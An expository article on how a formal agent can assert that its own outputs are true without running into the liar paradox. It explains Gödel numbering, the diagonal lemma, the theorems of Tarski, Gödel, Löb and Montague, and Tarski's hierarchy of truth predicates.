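# How a formal agent can certify its own statements as true without the liar paradox

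## What self-certification means

A formal agent is a program whose outputs are sentences of an exactly specified language. For example, a program might endlessly print sentences of arithmetic, such as "0 = 0", "2 + 2 = 4" and "there is no largest prime number". Self-certification is an agent's assertion, in its own language, that its own outputs are true. The arithmetic program would certify itself if it also printed, in the same language, sentences stating which of its outputs are true.

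A mathematician who has proved a theorem readily calls it true, and an agent that builds on its earlier results, or leaves work to a copy of itself, seems to need similar assurance. But if the agent's language can describe its own sentences and call them true, it also contains a sentence equivalent to the claim that this very sentence is not true. Philosophers have known the informal version, the liar paradox, since antiquity. From the 1930s on, logicians worked out what it implies for formal languages, and their theorems rely on a few notions.

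### Theories, proofs and truth

A formal language has a fixed list of symbols and mechanical rules for which strings of them are sentences. The language of arithmetic has a sign for zero, a sign s for "the next number after" (so that s(s(0)) names 2), signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables, and the logical words "not", "if ... then", "for all" and "there is". A theory starts from axioms in such a language. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. The definition of a formal system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires a mechanical procedure that can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules, so a computer can check any proof line by line.

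The usual theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic. It has a few axioms about succession, addition and multiplication, plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction is a scheme, a pattern that gives a separate axiom for each formula. A program can run through all finite lists of formulas, keep those that are proofs in Peano arithmetic, and print the sentences they prove. For that program, "I eventually print φ" is true exactly when φ is provable in Peano arithmetic.

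Whether the printed sentences are true is a separate question. The standard model of arithmetic is the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with ordinary addition and multiplication, and a sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds there. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that consistency is a fact about strings of symbols, while stating soundness requires first fixing what the language is about.

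Consistency does not guarantee soundness. The standard example is ω-inconsistency, a defect that Gödel named. A theory is ω-inconsistent when, for some formula F, it proves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on for every number, but also proves that some number lacks F. A program might, for instance, print about some computation "it has not stopped after 0 steps", "it has not stopped after 1 step", and so on for every number, and also print "it stops after some number of steps". Any finite set of these sentences is consistent with the computation stopping later, so the program may never print a contradiction. But the sentences cannot all be true of the ordinary numbers. They can all be true only in a non-standard model, a structure with extra "numbers" that come after all of 0, 1, 2 and the rest.

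### Sentences as numbers

The program's language has names for numbers and none for sentences. Gödel got round this in 1931 by giving every string of symbols a number of its own. In his scheme, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents it, each symbol first receives a small number: the sign 0 gets 1 and the sign = gets 5. The string "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and these numbers serve as exponents of the first three primes:

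2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Anyone can recover the string by factoring 2,430 into primes. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ, written as a numeral of the language, so ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the sign for zero with 2,430 copies of s in front of it. Other codings would also work, provided a machine can convert strings to numbers and back.

Facts about strings now have arithmetical counterparts. In this coding the variables x₁, x₂, x₃ have the codes 2¹², 2¹⁴, 2¹⁶, so the formula "x = 2¹²⁺²ʸ for some y" picks out exactly the codes of variables. The formula is literally about powers of two, and only a reader who knows the coding can read it as being about variables. The same method works for every property that a computer can check. Proofs are also strings (or lists of strings) with codes, and a computer can check them, so arithmetic has a formula Proof(p, x) that holds exactly when p codes a proof of the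 sentence with code x. The provability predicate Prov(x) abbreviates "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". With this predicate, the program can print a sentence of pure arithmetic which says that it prints a given sentence at some time.

### A sentence about itself

"This sentence is false" is an awkward starting point for a formal treatment because one can argue that "this sentence" doesn't refer to anything. Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, traces the repair to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Writing the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" twice, first in quotation marks and then without them, produces a complete English sentence that has a proper subject and describes itself. This method depends on English word order, and Serény observes that it fails in his native Hungarian, where the subject would need an article. Substitution, which puts a name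 in place of a variable, works in any language, and a formal language already has it.

The diagonal lemma uses substitution to produce self-reference on demand. It states that for every formula F(x) with one open place x there is a sentence D such that the theory proves

D if and only if F(⌜D⌝).

Very little arithmetic is needed. Robinson arithmetic, a version of Peano arithmetic without induction, is enough. The construction below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

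1. Let sub(a, n) be the function that takes the code a of a formula with one open place, and a number n, and returns the code of the sentence one gets by writing the numeral for n into that place. A computer can calculate it, so arithmetic has a formula S(a, n, y) that means "y = sub(a, n)".
2. Choose any formula F(x), and form B(x): "there is a y such that S(x, x, y) and F(y)".
3. B(x) is a string like any other, so it has a code. Call it k.
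4. Write the numeral for k into B(x). The result is the sentence D: "there is a y such that S(k, k, y) and F(y)".
5. Exactly one number y satisfies S(k, k, y), namely the code of what one gets by writing k into formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), and writing k into B(x) gives D. So y is the code of D.
6. D therefore amounts to F(⌜D⌝), and because the theory can prove the facts about S that steps 4 and 5 rely on, it proves the equivalence.

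This sort of self-reference does not by itself produce a paradox. For example, if F(x) is "x is even", the lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the code of D is even". Every code in the coding above is divisible by 2, so D is true, and Peano arithmetic proves it. If F(x) is "x is odd", the lemma gives a false sentence, which Peano arithmetic refutes.

Logicians often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property F, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading too much into the phrase. The lemma guarantees that D and F(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, and that the theory can prove this. They are still different strings with different codes, and the lemma does not make them synonymous.

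### The T-scheme and the liar

What would a formula have to do to count as a truth predicate, a formula True(x) that holds of exactly the codes of true sentences? In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test that nearly everyone since has adopted. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same should go for every other sentence. The T-scheme consists of all sentences of the form

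True(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ.

Under Tarski's criterion, Convention T, a definition of truth for a language must imply all of these sentences. They again form a scheme, with one instance for each φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits each instance into two steps that an agent might take. Capture goes from φ to "φ is true", and release goes from "φ is true" back to φ.

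The liar paradox uses the two steps to derive a contradiction. Serény credits the puzzle to Eubulides of Miletus, who in the fourth century BC asked whether a man who says that he is lying speaks truly. In logic, the liar sentence λ is the sentence "λ is not true". Suppose that λ is true. Then, by release, λ is not true, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that λ is not true. That is λ itself, so by capture λ is true, another contradiction. Since λ is either true or not true, a contradiction follows either way. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so a program that reasoned this way could print 0 = 1.

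Calling the liar neither true nor false works less well against λ than against "this sentence is false", because a sentence that is neither true nor false is still not true, and λ is equivalent to its own untruth. The argument uses a sentence equivalent to its own untruth, capture, release, the assumption that every sentence is either true or not true, and the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Keeping a truth predicate requires giving up or restricting at least one of these. The first is very hard to give up, because in an arithmetical theory with any formula True(x), the diagonal lemma applied to "not True(x)" produces such a sentence. The problem is therefore not confined to languages like English. Tarski turned the informal argument into a theorem about formal languages, and in 1955 Martin Löb proved a related limit on what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

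### True, provable and probable

An agent might endorse a sentence φ by calling it provable, calling it true, or giving it a high probability, and these are easy to confuse. Calling φ provable means saying that a certain string of symbols, a proof of φ, exists. This can be correct even when φ is false. If someone added 0 = 1 to the axioms, "0 = 1 is provable" would be a true statement about the new theory. Calling φ true commits the agent to φ itself, because the T-scheme makes "φ is true" equivalent to φ. Giving φ a probability is weaker than either. An agent that has not calculated the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ may reasonably give probability 0.9 to the claim that it is not a 7, even though the digit is fixed. If the digit turns out to be a 7, the agent has not asserted anything false.

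Whether a self-referring sentence leads to a contradiction depends on whether it is about truth or provability. In a story on the page *godel proof*, Gödel visits a "Universal Truth Machine" that supposedly answers every question correctly. He reads its program and writes down a sentence G, which states that the machine built on this program will never say that G is true. If the machine says G is true, G is false and the machine has made a mistake. If it never says so, G is true and no contradiction arises. G is about what a machine outputs, or in the formal version what a theory proves, and a sentence can be true without being output or proved. The liar sentence is about truth itself, so there is no similar gap to prevent a contradiction.

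### Three strengths of self-certification

"The program certifies its outputs" can mean three things, and the sections that follow measure every proposal by which of them it allows.

The weakest form of self-certification concerns a single output. The program prints 2 + 2 = 4, and then prints True(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝). If it does this after every output, it follows a rule that logicians call necessitation. The program certifies each sentence only after printing it, and these certificates do not determine what it will print later.

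The second strength is a scheme of promises given in advance. For each sentence φ, the program asserts "if I output φ, then φ":

Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For instance, the program can assert "if I print that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" before it has proved anything on the subject. This conditional contains no truth predicate, because the sentence φ itself follows the arrow, though with the T-scheme one can write True(⌜φ⌝) there instead. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives the scheme under its usual name, the local reflection principle; "proof reflection" is a plainer name. An important instance takes 0 = 1 as φ. Since the theory refutes 0 = 1, this instance yields "I never print 0 = 1", the standard way to write in arithmetic that the theory is consistent.

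The third strength is one sentence, "everything I output is true":

for all x, Prov(x) → True(x).

The universal sentence needs a truth predicate because the variable x stands for a number that codes a sentence, and a number cannot take the place of a sentence after the arrow. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) calls it impossible to express the principle without an extra truth predicate, and uses a scheme as an approximation. According to *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020), a scheme leaves the person describing the theory to generalise over all formulas, while the theory contains only the instances, whereas the universal sentence makes the generalisation in the theory's own language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* calls this sentence, the Global Reflection Principle, the fullest expression of a system's soundness, provided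 the truth predicate obeys suitable axioms. Without that condition, True(x) could hold of every number, and the sentence would then be true no matter what the system proved.

Given the T-scheme, the universal sentence implies every promise of the second kind. Applying it to the code of φ gives Prov(⌜φ⌝) → True(⌜φ⌝), and release then gives Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) notes that minimal conditions on the truth predicate are enough even for a somewhat stronger scheme, uniform reflection, in which one instance covers F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The converse fails in general. A proof is finite and can use only finitely many instances of a scheme, so an agent may hold every promise and still be unable to derive that all its outputs are true. It could even assert each instance and also assert that some output is untrue without contradicting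 itself, though it would then be ω-inconsistent.

It also matters whose outputs the sentence covers. The same encyclopedia entry describes a theory T(PA), which adds natural axioms for truth to Peano arithmetic and proves that everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true. An agent that reasons in T(PA) has therefore certified a weaker agent, one that reasons in Peano arithmetic. The stronger agent's own outputs include sentences with the word "true" in them, which Peano arithmetic never proves. To certify those, it would have to replace Peano arithmetic's provability predicate with its own.

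## The limits proved from 1931 to 1963

Four theorems, by Gödel, Tarski, Löb and the logician Richard Montague, determine how much self-certification a consistent agent can have. Below, T is the theory in which the agent reasons, so the agent's outputs are the theorems of T. T always contains enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma to hold.

### Tarski: truth and the agent's own language

Tarski's theorem has two forms, which textbooks often conflate. One concerns what a theory can prove. A theory T is inconsistent if it has a formula True(x) and proves every instance of the T-scheme for its own language.

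1. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)". T proves: λ if and only if not True(⌜λ⌝).
2. λ belongs to T's language, so the T-scheme has an instance for it. T proves: True(⌜λ⌝) if and only if λ.
3. Together these give: True(⌜λ⌝) if and only if not True(⌜λ⌝).
4. That is a contradiction, so T is inconsistent.

A single instance of the scheme is enough to produce a contradiction. For any formula proposed as a truth predicate, step 1 alone allows T to refute the instance for that formula's liar sentence. This holds whether True(x) abbreviates a long arithmetical formula or is a new symbol with its own axioms. *From Tarski to Gödel* (2018) states the theorem in this form, as a result about the set of all "Tarski biconditionals" for a theory's language.

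The other form concerns definability. No formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.

1. Suppose that an arithmetical formula True(x) does so in the standard model.
2. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ for which Robinson arithmetic proves "λ if and only if not True(⌜λ⌝)". The axioms of Robinson arithmetic are true, so this equivalence is true as well.
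3. If λ is true, then True(⌜λ⌝) is true by the supposition, and the equivalence makes λ false. If λ is false, then True(⌜λ⌝) is false, and the equivalence makes λ true.
4. Neither case is possible, so there is no such formula.

The definability form compares formulas with the standard model and does not involve a theory or its proofs, whereas the T-scheme form covers every theory with enough arithmetic, including unsound ones. Every sentence of arithmetic is true or false in the standard model, so the set of codes of true sentences exists, even though arithmetic cannot define it. The definability form therefore does not imply that arithmetical truth is unreal or vague. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) notes that second- or higher-order arithmetic, which can also generalise over sets of numbers, can define this set. That richer language still cannot define the set of its own true sentences.

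Gödel's first incompleteness theorem follows quickly from the undefinability of truth. Prov(x) is an arithmetical formula, so the set of codes of provable sentences is definable, unlike the set of codes of true sentences. The two sets therefore differ, and if T is sound, some true sentence is unprovable in T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first arrived at incompleteness this way, after noticing that truth is undefinable. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski described how the liar, an obstacle to defining truth in natural languages, becomes in formal languages a constructive argument that some truths have no proof.

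Tarski's theorem limits self-certification mainly by blocking the universal sentence "everything I output is true". That sentence needs a truth predicate for the agent's whole language, and any formula of the language used as one misclassifies at least one sentence. The theorem does not affect the promises "if I output φ, then φ", because they contain no truth predicate. The agent can also still certify individual sentences. The T-scheme can hold for every sentence that does not contain the word "true", and an agent with such a predicate can print True(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝) with its ordinary meaning. An observer with a richer language can also define truth for the agent's language and correctly state that all the agent's outputs are true. A later proposal could therefore drop the requirement that the T-scheme cover sentences containing the truth predicate itself.

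### Gödel: consistency

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, T does not prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency. An agent that reasons in T therefore cannot prove even the much smaller claim about itself, "I never print 0 = 1".

The proof depends on how T handles its own provability predicate. It is convenient to write □φ for Prov(⌜φ⌝), "φ is provable in T". Three facts, the derivability conditions, are enough for all sentences φ and ψ:

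- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 is necessitation for provability. It holds because any proof of φ has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of ψ. D3 is D1 formalized inside T. It is the hardest to establish because T has to prove a general fact about its own calculations.

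According to *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016), Gödel skipped that work in 1931, sketching the proof and promising the details in a later publication that never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in 1939, using a more awkward list of conditions, and Löb found the short list in 1955.

Write Con for "not □(0 = 1)". The proof runs as follows.

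1. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not Prov(x)". T proves: G if and only if not □G.
2. Suppose that T proves G. By D1 it proves □G, and by step 1 it proves "not □G". So a consistent T does not prove G.
3. Step 2 has a counterpart inside T. By step 1, T proves G → (□G → 0 = 1). D1 and D2 turn this into □G → (□□G → □(0 = 1)). D3 supplies □G → □□G, so T proves □G → □(0 = 1).
4. Turned round, this is Con → not □G. By step 1, "not □G" is equivalent to G, so T proves Con → G.
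5. If T proved Con, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

This argument can be formalised in T, so T proves Con → not □Con, as *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) shows. The agent can therefore print "if I never print 0 = 1, then I never print that I never print 0 = 1".

Con is the promise "if I output φ, then φ" with 0 = 1 as φ, so Gödel's theorem shows that a consistent agent cannot assert the full scheme of promises. The theorem also settles a case that Tarski's theorem leaves open, in which an agent has a flawed truth predicate but can prove that 0 = 1 is not true. If this agent also proved "for all x, Prov(x) → True(x)", it would prove Con. So a consistent agent of this kind cannot prove the universal sentence, even if its truth predicate is correct about almost nothing else. Single certificates are unaffected, and D1 guarantees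 one kind, since an agent that has proved φ can always prove that φ is provable.

None of this is a reason to doubt the agent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency, so a proof of Con in T would be poor evidence that T is consistent. Conversely, a consistent agent can assert its own inconsistency. An example is an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The new theory is consistent, because otherwise Peano arithmetic would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Yet the agent prints "I print 0 = 1 at some time", which is false.

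The theorem also doesn't rule out consistency arguments made outside T, because it concerns only what can be derived in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that a conclusive argument for consistency is possible for many theories. The theory T(PA), for example, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A proposal in which the agent produces such an argument about itself has to change the arithmetic, the logic or the provability predicate on which the derivability conditions depend.

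### Löb: promises about one's own proofs

Gödel's theorem rules out one promise but leaves open whether an agent could assert the more interesting ones, about sentences it has not yet settled. The answer came from a different question, which Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* relates. H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case looks incoherent.

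Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that Henkin's sentence H is provable. An earlier version of his note treated only H, and a referee suggested the general statement now called Löb's theorem: if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The theorem applies to H because H is constructed so that T proves □H → H.

1. Apply the diagonal lemma to "Prov(x) → φ". T proves: L if and only if (□L → φ).
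2. In particular, T proves L → (□L → φ). D1 and D2 turn this into □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. D3 supplies □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. By hypothesis T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □L → φ.
5. By step 1, that is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By D1, T proves □L, and step 4 then gives φ.

*Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2023) calls Löb's theorem a straightforward extension of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, with L in place of G. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. If T proves Con, it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

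To see what the theorem means for an agent, take Goldbach's conjecture, the open claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and call it C. Suppose that an agent reasoning in Peano arithmetic has found neither a proof nor a refutation of C. Its designers would like an advance assurance that a proof, if one turns up, will be right:

□C → C.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves the promise only if it proves C, even though the promise does not imply that C is true or that a proof of C exists. The six steps above convert a proof of the promise into a proof of C, so nobody can prove the promise first and leave the proof of C for later.

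If Peano arithmetic proves C, it also proves the promise, since a conditional with a provable second half is provable, but by then the promise is useless. If C is false, some even number is not the sum of two primes, a finite calculation shows this, and Peano arithmetic proves "not C". The promise then amounts to "Peano arithmetic does not also prove C", which is equivalent to consistency, so by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. If C is true but Peano arithmetic does not prove it, the promise is true because its first half is false, but Peano arithmetic does not prove the promise either.

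An outside observer who assumes only that Peano arithmetic is consistent can conclude what the agent cannot, that if the agent proves C, then C is true. If the agent proved C and C were false, the agent would also prove "not C" by the finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. Assuming consistency is enough for conjectures like C, which a single counterexample would refute. For more complicated sentences, the observer also has to assume some degree of soundness.

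A consistent theory thus proves exactly those promises whose φ it already proves. Almost nothing remains of the second strength of self-certification, even though everything Peano arithmetic proves is true of the numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Adding the promises about T as axioms yields a larger theory with its own provability predicate, and this theory again lacks the promises about that predicate. The rule "having proved □φ, assert φ" is much less dangerous than the conditional □φ → φ. If T is sound, it proves □φ only when it also proves φ, so the rule never adds a theorem.

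Löb also used his construction to produce a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, then A is true. That is what B means, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument makes every sentence true without using the word "not". The formal proof follows the same path up to step 3, where it reaches "φ is provable" instead of φ. Getting from there to φ requires the promise in step 4, so provability without the promise causes no paradox. Agents that act on proofs face this problem, which is called the Löbian obstacle.

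### Montague: knowledge, certainty and other names

In 1963 Montague showed that an agent does not avoid the problem by marking its outputs as "known", "certain" or "necessary" instead of "true" or "provable". Let N(x) be any formula of T's language. If T proves "if N(⌜φ⌝), then φ" for every φ, and also proves N(⌜φ⌝) whenever it proves φ, then a five-step proof shows that T is inconsistent. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) states the result for Peano arithmetic with an added knowledge predicate.

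1. Apply the diagonal lemma to "not N(x)". T proves: μ if and only if not N(⌜μ⌝).
2. By the scheme, T proves N(⌜μ⌝) → μ.
3. By steps 1 and 2, N(⌜μ⌝) implies its own negation. So T proves "not N(⌜μ⌝)".
4. By step 1, T proves μ.
5. By necessitation, T proves N(⌜μ⌝), which contradicts step 3.

If N stands for knowledge, μ is the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". Suppose the agent knows μ. Whatever anyone knows is true, so the agent does not know μ, which contradicts the supposition. The agent therefore does not know μ, so μ is true. The agent has now proved μ, and so presumably knows it.

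Tarski's contradiction used capture for arbitrary sentences, including ones that nobody had proved. Knowledge releases but does not capture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, because there are truths that nobody knows. Montague's proof needs capture only for sentences that T has already proved. This is much harder to reject, because few people would deny that an agent comes to know what it proves from axioms it knows.

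Montague had come close to this result three years earlier with David Kaplan. Their knower paradox assumes that the agent knows that whatever it knows is true. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) attributes the paradox to this assumption, and proves that a weaker theory of knowledge, in a logic without necessitation, is consistent. Under the weaker theory, everything the agent knows may be true, but the agent does not know this.

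Montague's theorem rules out combining the first two strengths in one predicate. The agent cannot stamp every output and also promise, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if stamped. Either half is consistent on its own. A predicate that holds of every number satisfies necessitation, and a predicate that holds of none satisfies the scheme, but neither is useful as a certificate. Provability is a nontrivial predicate that satisfies necessitation, by D1. With □ in place of N, Montague's proof shows, without D2 or D3, that a consistent T cannot prove the promise for G. Löb's theorem needs all three conditions and identifies every promise that a consistent T cannot prove. As before, an observer may know that everything with the agent's stamp is true.

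### Assumptions that a proposal can drop

Each proof breaks if one of its ingredients is missing. The table lists the candidates.

| Assumption | Where the proofs use it | What a proposal could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The T-scheme covers sentences that contain "true" | Tarski, step 2 | Limit the truth predicate to part of the language |
| Classical logic with two truth values | Tarski, step 4 | Leave some sentences undecided, or allow degrees of truth |
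| An argument may use a premise more than once | Gödel and Löb, step 3 | Adopt a logic that restricts repeated use |
| T has enough arithmetic | All four, step 1; also D1 to D3 | Weaken the arithmetic |
| Prov(x) satisfies D1 to D3 | Gödel, steps 2 and 3; Löb, steps 2, 3 and 6 | Describe the agent's proofs by an unusual formula |
| "If N(φ), then φ" holds for every φ | Löb, step 4; Montague, step 2 | Endorse sentences without promising that they are true |
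| Necessitation applies to every theorem | Montague, step 5 | Stamp only some theorems |
| Endorsement is all or nothing | All four | Assign probabilities |

Giving up the principle that every sentence is either true or not true does not by itself block the liar paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the argument that never uses this principle. It assumes that the liar sentence λ is true, derives a contradiction, and concludes that λ is not true. That conclusion is λ itself, so λ is true after all. Gödel's theorems likewise hold in intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic without the principle.

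Step 3 of Gödel's proof uses the premise □G twice, first to obtain □□G → □(0 = 1) and then to obtain □□G. Classical logic permits this reuse under a rule called contraction. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* shows that Gödel's argument presupposes contraction for statements of the form □φ, so a logic that limited how often such premises could be used would block the proof.

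Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication settles every sentence in its language, as Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929, but it is too weak to describe its own proofs. Robinson arithmetic is enough for Gödel's first theorem, while the standard proofs of the second need a stronger theory. A version of the second theorem holds for Robinson arithmetic, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether the unprovable sentence expresses consistency in so weak a theory.

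In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a different provability predicate that can make a consistency statement provable. It holds of φ if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of "not φ". If T is consistent, Rosser's predicate holds of exactly the provable sentences. But T can prove that it does not hold of 0 = 1. Let k be the code of a proof that 0 ≠ 1. T can check one by one that no number up to k codes a proof of 0 = 1, and any larger number fails Rosser's condition because k is smaller. The certificate is correct but nearly useless, because it guarantees only that a proof of 0 = 1, if there were one, would have a larger code than some proof of 0 ≠ 1.

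Whether such a predicate expresses provability is partly a philosophical question. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) treats D1 to D3 as necessary for this, and acknowledges that the philosopher Michael Detlefsen argues against it. Gödel's second theorem can also be proved without D2, as Robert Jeroslow found, but *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) constructs three Rosser predicates to show that certain other sets of conditions are too weak for some versions of the theorem. Being able to choose other predicates or conditions is of little help to a designer who wants to know whether an agent's actual proofs ever reach 0 = 1, because the standard predicate is the one that describes those proofs step by step.

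Necessitation can be adjusted more finely. In 1960 John Myhill proposed applying it only to purely arithmetical sentences, which excludes μ because μ contains the predicate N. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) shows that a paradox still arises under Myhill's restriction, and repairs the restriction by basing it on how a premise was derived instead of which symbols it contains. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* keeps a knowledge predicate that applies to all sentences, including those about knowledge, and uses a separate truth predicate to state the principle that whatever is known is true.

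The mathematician Nik Weaver gives up the scheme "if N(φ), then φ". In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), he argues that Tarski's demand was too strong, because a sentence that applies "true" to itself may be meaningless, and the T-scheme makes sense only for meaningful sentences. He reasons in intuitionistic logic and adds a predicate for assertibility, where a sentence is assertible if reason compels one to affirm it. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is assertible, then 0 = 1". Assuming it is assertible, Weaver can derive that 0 = 1 is assertible, but not 0 = 1 itself, much as Löb's proof would stop at step 3 without the promise. He accepts that we therefore cannot rule out in advance a rationally compelling proof of a falsehood, since nobody has an outside guarantee that an ever-growing stock of axioms will stay consistent.

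Peano arithmetic with this predicate is consistent and proves that all its own theorems are assertible. This statement has the form of the universal certificate, with "assertible" in place of "true". An agent reasoning in Weaver's system could print it but could not prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

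## Certifying up to a fixed level, 1933 to 1981

In his 1933 work on truth, Tarski avoided the liar paradox by keeping the language whose sentences he called true separate from the language in which he called them true. An agent that respects this separation can certify many statements as true, but only in a language one level above the one in which they are written.

### Tarski's series of languages

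Let L₀ be the language of arithmetic. L₁ adds a predicate True₁, with the T-scheme for every sentence of L₀. L₂ adds True₂, with the T-scheme for every sentence of L₁, and so on. An agent that uses L₁ can print True₁(⌜2 + 2 = 4⌝), but it needs True₂ to call that True₁ sentence true.

The diagonal lemma still produces a liar sentence at every level. In L₁ it gives a sentence λ₁ equivalent to "λ₁ is not True₁". But λ₁ contains True₁, so it is not a sentence of L₀, and the T-scheme for True₁ has no instance for it. If True₁ holds only of sentences of L₀, then λ₁ is not True₁. By the equivalence, λ₁ therefore holds, and an agent with L₂ can call it True₂ without contradiction.

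With suitable axioms, an agent at one level can assert that everything the agent below it outputs is true, but no agent can assert this of itself. The series has no top level, because each language contains sentences that can be called true only in the next one. Tarski's remedy therefore replaces the single English word "true" with infinitely many predicates. The philosopher Saul Kripke objected in 1975 that speakers often cannot know which of these predicates they need.

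Generalising over the levels does not restore a single notion of truth. Weaver (2011), in *Truth and the Liar Paradox*, considers the sentence "This sentence is not true at any level of Tarski's construction". If a language can express this sentence, one can prove it by contradiction, because if it were true at some level, it would hold, and so it would be true at no level. The agent may therefore assert the sentence, but none of the agent's truth predicates applies to it. One can add a predicate that does, but the same construction then produces a new sentence to which the added predicate does not apply.

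The levels need a bottom. In 1989 the logician Albert Visser studied a series without one, in which each truth predicate covers only sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers, so that True₁ relies on True₂, True₂ on True₃, and so on forever. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding the T-schemes for such a series to Peano arithmetic gives a theory with no standard model.

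### Truth definitions inside arithmetic

An agent that has only the language of arithmetic can imitate Tarski's levels without any new symbols. The simplest case goes back to Tarski himself. For a finite list of sentences ψ₁, ..., ψₖ, the formula

(x = ⌜ψ₁⌝ and ψ₁) or ... or (x = ⌜ψₖ⌝ and ψₖ)

is a truth predicate for exactly those sentences. Its length grows with the list, so it cannot cover infinitely many sentences. A better method limits how complicated the sentences are instead of how many there are.

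The complexity of a sentence here depends on its quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there is". A bounded quantifier ranges only over the numbers below some given value, as in "for every x < 3". A Σ₁ sentence puts one or more unbounded "there is" quantifiers in front of a formula that has only bounded quantifiers. A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, does the same with "for all". Σₙ and Πₙ sentences begin with n alternating blocks of unbounded quantifiers, starting with "there is" for Σₙ and "for all" for Πₙ. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a Σₙ or Πₙ sentence for some n.

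The blog post *Topics in Nonstandard Arithmetic 7* (2020) explains the bounded case by means of a tree. Take the sentence B(2):

for every x < 3 there is a y < 2 such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

The root of the tree is the sentence itself. Its three branches replace x with 0, 1 and 2, and each branch splits in two, replacing y with 0 and 1. The six endpoints contain no quantifiers and can be checked by arithmetic alone.

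| x | y = 0 | y = 1 | Some y works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 = 0 or 0 = 1: true | 0 = 2 or 0 = 3: false | yes |
| 1 | 1 = 0 or 1 = 1: true | 1 = 2 or 1 = 3: false | yes |
| 2 | 2 = 0 or 2 = 1: false | 2 = 2 or 2 = 3: true | yes |

Some y works for every x, so B(2) is true. The tree, with "true" or "false" written at each point, is finite, so it has a code number. Let Tr₀(x) be the formula "x codes a sentence with only bounded quantifiers, and some number codes a correctly labelled tree for it with 'true' at the root". Checking a tree only requires comparing each point with its immediate successors, so the same formula works for any number of bounded quantifiers. The details are laborious. According to the post, Richard Kaye's textbook takes nineteen pages to reach the definition of truth for bounded sentences, then gives the definitions for all the higher levels in a quarter of a page.

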